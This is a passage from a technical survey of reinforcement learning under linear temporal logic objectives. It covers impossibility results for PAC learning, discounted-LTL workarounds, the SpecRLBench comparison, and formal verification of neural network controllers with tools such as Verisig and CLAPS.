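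Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, showed that none exists for a formula as simple as "eventually reach the goal". Their argument compares two nearly identical environments. For example, a robot could be in a hall with a red button and a green button. In world A, the red button opens a door to the goal and the green button opens a trapdoor to a pit. In world B, the buttons' effects are swapped. Each press works only with a small probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. A robot that knows which world it is in can press the correct button until it works, so it succeeds with certainty.

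Suppose that nothing happens in $N$ training presses. The robot has then seen exactly the same thing in both worlds, so it has no basis for learning different policies. Whatever policy it learns, its success probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, because the press that finally works leads to the goal in one world and to the pit in the other. The policy therefore can't succeed more than half the time in both. The chance of seeing nothing in $N$ presses is at least $(1-p)^N$, and in that case the algorithm has at least an even chance of failing in one of the worlds. To keep the risk of failure below $\delta$, it needs

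$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \leq \delta, \quad\text{or}\quad N \geq \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For a 10% risk, this comes to about 160 samples if $p = 0.01$ and about 16,000 if $p = 0.0001$. No fixed number of samples is enough for every $p$. The bound also holds for algorithms that can try any action in any state, so being able to restart in the middle of a task, which DiRL relies on, would not help.

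Alur and colleagues had independently found a similar result for formulas of the form "always stay safe". In their example, the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state for good. In one environment, staying is perfectly safe, while the second state carries a tiny risk at every step. In the other, the risks are reversed. Over an endless run, even a tiny risk at every step makes failure certain, so no policy is close to the best in both environments.

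Their definition of PAC allows an algorithm to output at most $N$ bad policies. Most of the first $2N+1$ policies would then have to be good for the first environment, and most would have to be good for the second. If the risks are small enough, the agent will probably see no failure during those steps in either environment, so its training will look the same as in a third environment with no failures. There, each of the two majorities would have to occur with a probability of at least 0.8. This is impossible, because the two majorities can't occur together and their probabilities would add up to more than 1.

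Alur and colleagues remark that the proof can be adapted to "eventually". The proof sketch in the 2025 tutorial concludes that the learned policy must have no chance of success in one of the two environments. This is slightly too strong, because a policy that begins with a coin toss can succeed half the time in each. Even that policy is too far from the best one to meet a guarantee with a tolerance below one half, so the theorem still holds.

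Alur and colleagues showed that no algorithm has a guarantee for the whole class of safety formulas. Yang and colleagues proved a stronger result, which covers each LTL formula separately. A PAC guarantee is possible exactly when the formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Safe for the next 100 steps" is finitary, but "always safe" is not.

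Yang and colleagues classify SPECTRL tasks as learnable because SPECTRL formulas apply to runs of a fixed length, so some algorithm with a PAC guarantee exists for these tasks when the environment has finitely many states. Their result does not give the SPECTRL or DiRL algorithms that guarantee, since both train neural networks, often in continuous spaces, and DiRL's search order is a heuristic.

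Yang and colleagues also tested several existing LTL algorithms, including on the two-button problem with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. As $p$ fell, the number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy in nine runs out of ten rose steeply. But both theorems concern the worst case. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms often work well in practice, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible.

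### Ways around the results

One response is to keep discounted rewards and choose the discount to suit the environment. In *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019) pair the environment with an automaton for the formula, give a reward in the automaton's accepting states, and use a different discount factor there than elsewhere. If both factors are close enough to 1, the policy with the highest reward is also the most likely to satisfy the formula. How close they must be depends on the transition probabilities, as it did at the junction.

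Another response is to stop discounting rewards at every step. Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues showed in 2020 that a method can apply a discount only at steps that earn a reward, so that a long wait does not reduce the value of later rewards. Cameron Voloshin, Abhinav Verma and Yisong Yue developed a related idea, eventual discounting, in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023). Jothimurugan and colleagues credit eventual discounting with preserving optimal behaviour. This approach does not conflict with the impossibility proof, which assumes that rewards lose value at every step.

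Long-run average reward also ignores early delays. At the junction, a robot that earns 1 per step at the dock averages 1 if it turns right and 0.5 if it turns left, which matches the satisfaction probabilities. Alur and colleagues proved in 2021 that averages work for "eventually" and "always", but they found an obstacle for "always eventually". A robot that keeps visiting the gate, but ever more rarely, satisfies the formula and still has a low average. They showed that no single reward machine that reads only labels such as "at the gate" can work for "always eventually" in every environment. They asked whether a machine tailored to the environment's states and actions could work.

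*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024), by researchers in Singapore and Tel Aviv, gives a positive answer. Building the machine requires knowing the states and actions but not the probabilities. The machine also needs memory. In the paper's example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. Without memory, a car that stops once and then drives on forever gets the same long-run average reward as a car that never stops. A machine that counts visits can start giving rewards after the first visit and stop at the second.

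The same paper answers another of the group's open questions. It gives an algorithm that solves a sequence of discounted problems, producing policies that converge to the best one for any LTL formula. Convergence is weaker than a PAC guarantee, because the user never knows how close the current policy is to the best one.

Alur's group itself chose to change the logic. Working with Mateo Perez, Fabio Somenzi and Ashutosh Trivedi of the University of Colorado Boulder, Alur and colleagues studied discounted LTL, which Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman had proposed earlier. In this logic a run has a value between 0 and 1:

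- "Eventually $p$" is worth $\lambda^n$ if $p$ first holds at step $n$, and 0 if it never holds.
- "Always $p$" is worth $1 - \lambda^n$ if $p$ first fails at step $n$, and 1 if it never fails.

With $\lambda = 0.99$, a robot that stays safe for 500 steps has a value above 0.99. A risk of one in a million per step therefore hardly affects this value, and PAC learning becomes possible because the agent no longer needs to detect that risk.

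The drawback of discounted LTL is that it changes the task. At the junction, with $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, turning left has a value of 0.45 and turning right about 0.07, so left is the better turn, as it was under the discounted reward. Discounted LTL suits a user who cares about speed, but it doesn't solve the original problem for a user who only wants the robot to arrive.

Discounting can also make the best policy more complicated. In ordinary LTL, no run satisfies "always $p$ and eventually not $p$". In discounted LTL with $\lambda = 0.99$, the best run keeps $p$ true for about 69 steps and then makes it false, which gives a value of about 0.5. A policy must count steps to do this, and the count grows as $\lambda$ approaches 1. If different parts of a formula have different discount factors, the best policy may need unlimited memory. If the whole formula uses one discount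 factor, finite memory is enough, and a reward machine with ordinary discounted rewards can express the formula.

| Specification | Memory for the best policy | Computing it with known probabilities | PAC learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine, discounted | Finite | Possible | Possible |
| LTL | Finite | Possible | Impossible in general |
| Discounted LTL, several factors | Sometimes infinite | Open in 2023 | Possible |
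| Discounted LTL, one factor | Finite | Possible | Possible |

A user can also keep ordinary LTL and supply more information about the environment. If the robot in the hall with two buttons knows that $p$ is at least 0.01, it can press one button until something happens, and the chance that 459 presses all do nothing is below 1%. Jothimurugan and colleagues list several PAC results that rely on such knowledge. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2024) use the mixing time, a measure of how quickly an environment settles into its long-run behaviour. Jakub Svoboda, Bansal and Krishnendu Chatterjee (2024) use a probabilistic bound on the length of runs for tasks that require reaching a goal. These results help only if the user has the information, which is often as hard to obtain as the probabilities.

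### One policy for many formulas

SPECTRL and DiRL also have to train new policies for each specification. In SPECTRL, a new formula requires a new task monitor and therefore new networks. DiRL's edge policies are harder to reuse than they look, because each depends on where the previous policy ends, and in a new task the robot may enter a room through a different door.

Later methods train a single policy on many formulas and then give it new ones. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) compares five of these methods. Their differences are easiest to see on a test formula that requires the agent to avoid green until it reaches blue or magenta, then avoid green until it reaches yellow.

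- LTL2Action, by Pashootan Vaezipoor and colleagues (2021), rewrites the formula as the robot advances. Once the robot has reached blue, what remains is "avoid green until yellow". A graph neural network turns the remaining formula into an input for the policy.
- GCRL-LTL, by Wenjie Qiu, Wensen Mao and He Zhu (2023), converts the formula into an automaton and searches it for a promising sequence of subgoals. A policy that can pursue individual goals then carries out the sequence.
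- RAD-embeddings, by Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2024), first learns to summarise automata as lists of numbers and then trains a policy that takes these summaries as input.
- DeepLTL, by Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate (2025), gives the policy a summary of a whole sequence of subgoals, here blue or magenta and then yellow, with green to avoid.
- GenZ-LTL (2025) gives the policy only the current subgoal and what to avoid on the way. When the robot reaches blue, the policy receives "yellow, avoiding green" as its next task.

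Bansal's group has taken a different approach, called inductive generalisation. Vignesh Subramanian, Rohit Kushwah, Subhajit Roy and Bansal (2024) consider families of tasks that follow a regular pattern, and aim to learn from some tasks in a family how to produce policies for others.

### SpecRLBench

Guo and colleagues, at Boston University, released SpecRLBench in April 2026 because researchers had mostly tested such methods in a few environments they chose themselves. Its 19 environment variants include a grid of letters, a flat area with coloured zones for various simulated robots, and a robot arm that must reach or avoid coloured regions. Some variants have moving zones, limited sensors, camera input or several robots.

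The main comparison measured how often each method satisfied formulas of finite length. "Familiar" formulas came from the same distribution as the training formulas, and "unseen" ones did not. Each figure is an average over five training runs with 100 trials each.

| Method | Zones, familiar | Zones, unseen | Letters, unseen | Arm, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
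| GCRL-LTL | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| DeepLTL | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

LTL2Action almost never succeeded on unseen formulas. Guo and colleagues attribute such drops to longer subgoal sequences and kinds of automata not covered in training. GenZ-LTL largely avoids the problem because even a long new formula breaks down into short steps like those in its training. It appears to come from the same team as the benchmark, so a comparison by another group would be valuable.

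The benchmark also includes endless tasks, such as visiting blue and green again and again while never touching yellow or magenta. A finite test can reveal a violation of such a task but can never confirm success. Guo and colleagues therefore report violations, along with the number of times a run visits the automaton's accepting states. On endless tasks in the coloured zones, GCRL-LTL broke the safety rule in 46% of runs, DeepLTL in 34% and GenZ-LTL in 4%. Of the three, only GenZ-LTL treats safety as a hard constraint during training. The other two rely on a threshold that is difficult to set.

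A policy that sees one subgoal at a time can't prepare for the next. This matters in DiRL's nine-room task, where the easier first room leads to a wall. The zone and letter environments seem to contain few choices like this, so GenZ-LTL's high scores there don't show that it would choose the correct room. Guo and colleagues did find that every method took more steps than necessary on the letter grid when there were regions to avoid.

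SpecRLBench cites SPECTRL and DiRL as related work, along with the 2025 tutorial, LSTS and DistSPECTRL, but it does not test SPECTRL or DiRL. The five methods it compares take LTL formulas or automata as input, and its descriptions of them do not suggest that they draw on SPECTRL's language or DiRL's algorithm. GCRL-LTL is the most similar because it searches a weighted graph for a good path, but that technique is too common to show that the method derives from either. The clearest link between the group and this newer work is Bansal, who took part in both.

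## Verifying neural network controllers

Researchers measured the success rates in the previous sections by running a trained policy many times and counting how often it succeeded. If a policy completes 1,000 independent runs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That figure applies only to starting states like the ones sampled, and it does not rule out rare failures. Training toward a formula does not rule them out either, because the reward often only approximates the formula and the learning algorithm may not find the best policy. Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), who worked on the problem in parallel with the Penn group, note that learning algorithms do not guarantee a correct closed-loop system. In a closed loop, the network steers a physical system (the plant), and each action changes what the network observes next.

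Reachability analysis can prove that a system is safe. It begins with a set of starting states, such as every position within 10 cm of the middle of a hallway, and computes a set that contains every state the system could reach from there. If that set includes no unsafe state, every run from those starting states is safe. Exact sets are usually impossible to compute for nonlinear systems, so the tools compute somewhat larger ones. A tool may therefore fail to prove that a safe system is safe, but a correctly built tool never certifies an unsafe one. Unlike reinforcement learning, the analysis needs equations for the plant.

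### Verisig: a network as a moving system

Earlier tools could prove facts about a network by itself, such as a bound on its output. They mostly handled piecewise-linear networks, and their methods could not represent the nonlinear motion of a typical plant. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) represents both the network and the plant as hybrid systems, which mix continuous change with discrete jumps. The team, all at Penn, included Alur, Pappas and Lee, and Alur had studied hybrid systems since the early 1990s.

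Their method depends on a property of the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many networks apply in each neuron:

$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{d\sigma}{dz} = \sigma(z)\,(1-\sigma(z)).$$

A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant to get a total $z$, and outputs $\sigma(z)$. Verisig introduces an artificial clock $t$ and the function $g(t) = \sigma(tz)$. By the chain rule,

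$$\frac{dg}{dt} = z\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(0) = 0.5, \qquad g(1) = \sigma(z).$$

The neuron's output is therefore the state that a simple dynamical system reaches after one unit of time. Suppose a neuron has one input $y$, a weight of 2 and a constant of $-1$, so $z = 2y - 1$. If $y$ lies between 1 and 1.5, then $z$ lies between 1 and 2. Every path starts at 0.5, and by $t = 1$ the paths range from 0.731 to 0.881. A reachability tool can follow all of them together.

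For a full network, each layer becomes one mode of the hybrid system. When the clock reaches 1, the system jumps to the next mode, computes the totals for the next layer, and resets the clock to 0 and the neurons to 0.5. After the last layer, the output goes to the plant as a control command. Verisig passes the combined system to Flow\*, an existing reachability tool. The method also works for the hyperbolic tangent, a similar S-shaped function, but not for the widely used ReLU, which has a sharp corner.

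Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig on Mountain Car, a standard learning problem in which a weak car must first back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. The problem usually counts as solved if the average reward over 100 trials is at least 90. The researchers instead tried to use Verisig to prove a reward of at least 90 from every starting position in the usual range. The network had two hidden layers of 16 neurons. They divided the starting positions into 13 intervals, and Verisig verified 12 of them in 8 to 24 minutes each. It failed on the leftmost interval, where the researchers then found a starting point with a reward of only 88, a shortfall that could easily go unnoticed in an average over random trials.

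In the second test, a quadrotor had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path to avoid obstacles. Its network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons and chose among eight actions. Verisig verified all 16 starting regions, taking 11 to 59 minutes for each. The discrete choice of action caused most of the difficulty, because Verisig had to follow every sequence of choices that the uncertainty allowed.

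### The racing car

Both of those networks received the plant's state directly. The same group's *Case Study* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) instead considered a small racing car that steered by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser rays. The goal was to prove that the car, driving at constant throttle through a hallway with a right-angle turn, would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds. The researchers trained the networks with a hand-written reward that included a penalty for sharp steering, meant to make the controllers smoother and easier to verify.

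Each lidar reading depends on the car's position and heading. If a wall is 0.75 metres away, a ray at 80 degrees from the perpendicular travels 4.32 metres before it hits the wall, and one at 81 degrees travels 4.79 metres. One degree of uncertainty about the heading here makes the reading uncertain by almost half a metre. A ray near a corner could hit either of two walls, so the tool must follow both cases. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

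A full lidar scan has 1,081 rays. Verisig verified seven of the twelve controllers that used 21 rays. To limit the approximation error, the researchers cut the 20 cm range of starting positions into slices of 0.5 or 0.2 cm, which took between one and 2.4 hours each on average. With 41 rays, 98 of 100 slices finished for the smaller network, and the other two were still running after 24 hours. No slices finished with 61 rays. Only about a tenth of the verification time was spent on the network, and most of the rest was spent on the car and its lidar. Larger networks were not always harder to verify, because smoothness mattered as well as size.

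The researchers then covered most of the hallway's reflective surfaces, which can make a wall invisible to a ray, and drove the real car ten times with each of the twelve 21-ray controllers. About 90% of these runs were safe. The seven verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs and the five others in 45 of 50. These figures show little correlation between verification and safe behaviour, although Ivanov and colleagues call the two "strongly correlated". The runs are better evidence about how accurate the lidar model is in a hallway without reflections.

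With the surfaces uncovered, two of the verified controllers were safe in only 2 of their 20 combined runs, while the other five were safe in 45 of 50. Removing five rays near the turn in simulation reproduced much of this pattern, but the researchers could not train a controller that handled the missing rays.

### Verisig 2.0

Approximation error made such thin slices necessary. A later version of Verisig had already replaced the differential equation with a Taylor model, which is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. For example, the polynomial $0.5 + z/4$ is within 0.003 of $\sigma(z)$ for $z$ between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The polynomial preserves how the outputs depend on the inputs, but the error intervals still grow from layer to layer and from step to step.

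*Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) reduced this growth in two ways. The first, preconditioning, rotates a set of possible values to line up with the axes before putting a box around it, because a box fits a tilted set badly. For example, the smallest upright box around a strip of length 1 and width 0.01, tilted by 45 degrees, has about 50 times the strip's area. The second, shrink wrapping, applies when the error interval becomes too large. It replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger one that has no separate error, which slows later growth. The tool can also process the neurons within a layer on separate processor cores.

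The evaluation covered ten control problems with 17 networks. Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of the networks, and the older Verisig verified 11. On one slice of the racing-car problem, Verisig 2.0 cut the time from 14.5 hours to about one hour on a single core. A Mountain Car network with two layers of 200 neurons, which the older Verisig could not verify, took 21 minutes on 40 cores. The largest speed-up over the older Verisig was 21-fold, also with 40 cores. Verisig 2.0 was slower on the small Mountain Car network, taking 48 seconds compared with 33 for the older Verisig.

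These times are for tools from 2019 and 2021. A later tool, *POLAR-Express* (2023), had the best speed and precision in a comparison with six others.

### One segment at a time

Even a precise tool accumulates error over a long drive. If each turn made the computed set 1.5 times wider than it should be, the set would be about 58 times too wide after ten turns. Ivanov, Jothimurugan, Steve Hsu, Shaan Vaidya, Alur and Bastani addressed this in 2021 by dividing the task, much as DiRL does for training. Their method, described in a chapter of Jothimurugan's dissertation, was inspired by Hoare logic, a way of proving a program correct piece by piece.

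Their simulated racing car drives on tracks built from five kinds of segment: straights, right-angle turns to either side and sharper turns to either side. Each kind has an entry region and an exit region, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The proof has two parts:

- From every state in a segment's entry region, the car reaches the exit region without touching a wall.
- Every state in an exit region lies inside the entry region of whichever segment comes next.

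Together these imply that the car is safe on any track made of such segments, in any number and order. The approximation error has to stay small only until the end of one segment. If the computed set fits inside the exit region there, the next proof starts from its own fixed entry region, so no error carries over.

The method works only if the controller brings the car back to a narrow region after every turn. For the lidar car, the entry region was 8 cm wide in a 1.5-metre track, with headings within a quarter of a degree of straight ahead. A search algorithm proposed the regions from simulated runs, and Verisig checked them after enlarging them slightly to allow for its own error. The researchers used hand-written rewards that favoured the middle of the track, and changed them three or four times before a proof succeeded. Because straights could have any length, the proof also had to show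 by induction that the car keeps returning to a small set of headings and distances from the wall as it moves forward.

The car also had to work out from lidar which kind of segment it was in. Separate networks predicted this and were sometimes wrong at a distance, so the proof covered the whole controller, including wrong predictions. Splitting the task also helped training. Single networks trained on a full track never completed a safe lap, even with up to 256 neurons per layer, while the combined controller learned quickly with 64.

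The proofs took about 36,500 hours of computation in total, or 19 days on the group's 80-core machine if every core stayed busy. Each of the four turns required 1,000 cases, which took 5.8 to 12.2 hours on average, depending on the turn. Much of this time was needed because the controller acted only ten times a second, so the car could be 24 cm into a segment before the controller first responded to it. When Jothimurugan and colleagues ignored this delay, each turn needed only 20 cases of two to three hours. In a simpler version, where smaller networks received the car's exact state, each turn took 24 cases of less than five minutes. These runs used the original Verisig, so newer tools would probably need less time.

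### CLAPS: proving a probability

The racing-car proofs assume that taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) drops this assumption. It introduces CLAPS, a method that trains policies for SPECTRL formulas and proves a lower bound on the probability that a policy satisfies its formula. None of the five researchers was at the University of Pennsylvania, but one, Thomas Henzinger, served on Jothimurugan's dissertation committee.

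CLAPS builds DiRL's abstract graph and trains a policy for each edge it needs. Along with each policy, it learns a certificate, which is a function $V$ that assigns a number to every state. The certificate is valid for some $\lambda > 1$ and $\gamma < 1$ if:

- $V$ is never negative, and outside the target it stays above some fixed positive number.
- $V$ is at most 1 at every starting state.
- $V$ is at least $\lambda$ at every unsafe state.
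- Until the system reaches the target or $V$ exceeds $\lambda$, the expected value of $V$ after the next step is at most $\gamma$ times its present value.

The argument resembles one about a gambler who starts with one coin and plays only unfavourable games. The gambler's expected wealth never exceeds one coin, so the chance of ever holding ten is at most one in ten. Similarly, a system that starts with $V \leq 1$ has a chance of at most $1/\lambda$ of ever reaching an unsafe state. The system also cannot avoid both the target and the unsafe states forever, because $V$ keeps shrinking on average but has a positive minimum outside the target. It therefore reaches the target safely with probability at least $1 - 1/\lambda$.

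Žikelić and colleagues proved a better bound:

$$\Pr[\text{reach the target safely}] \geq 1 - \frac{\gamma^N}{\lambda}.$$

Here $N$ is a number of steps within which $V$ cannot climb from 1 to $\lambda$, given how far the system can move in one step and how steeply $V$ can change. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and values from their test environment, $\lambda = 10$ gives about 92% instead of 90%, and $\lambda = 100$ gives about 99.9% instead of 99%. Without the target, the certificate becomes a stochastic barrier function, a tool for proving safety that Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and Pappas worked on in 2004.

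CLAPS multiplies the bounds along a path, as DiRL multiplies its estimates. Unlike DiRL's estimates, a CLAPS certificate holds for every state in the edge's starting region, however the robot got there.

| | DiRL | Racing-car proofs | CLAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Estimated probability | Proof of safety and progress | Proved lower bound on probability |
| Starting states covered | A sample | All in the entry region | All in the starting region |
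| Random disturbances | Yes | No | Yes |
| Needs a model of the plant | No | Yes | Yes |

The test environment was DiRL's nine rooms with random noise added to each movement. A single policy for the whole task sometimes hit a wall, and the verification procedure could not prove any bound for it. CLAPS found a path of three edges with proved lower bounds of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5% on the probability of success, which gave a lower bound of 33.0% for the whole path. The true probability may be much higher, since none of the plotted runs entered an unsafe area. But a user who required a proved probability of at least 50% would have received no policy.

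Žikelić and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be loose and that the algorithm may return nothing. In later work on AutoSpec, Ambadkar and colleagues, including two of the CLAPS researchers, went back to estimating success probabilities from samples.

### When the model is wrong

All these proofs are about equations, which may leave out something important, as the lidar model left out reflections. A proof that avoids accumulated error has the same weakness. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used a logic for hybrid systems to prove that a highway car with a neural network controller never collides, however long the trip. Their model covers a single lane with cars ahead or behind, and allows for varying reaction times and braking force. They found inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulator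 that came with it. After trying to repair these, they still found numerous counterexamples, which they took as signs of problems in the training environment.

Camera images are harder to model than lidar scans. In a plain hallway, a short formula gives the length of each lidar ray, but an image depends on lighting, surfaces and everything else in view. The networks best suited to images were also too large for the closed-loop tools of 2019. Ivanov and colleagues said those tools would have to handle networks of more than a few hundred neurons.

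Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest using statistical verification to check controllers without a model. It would use samples from the real system or a simulator to give a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. They also say the segment-by-segment method might be adapted to use samples instead of a reachability proof for each segment.
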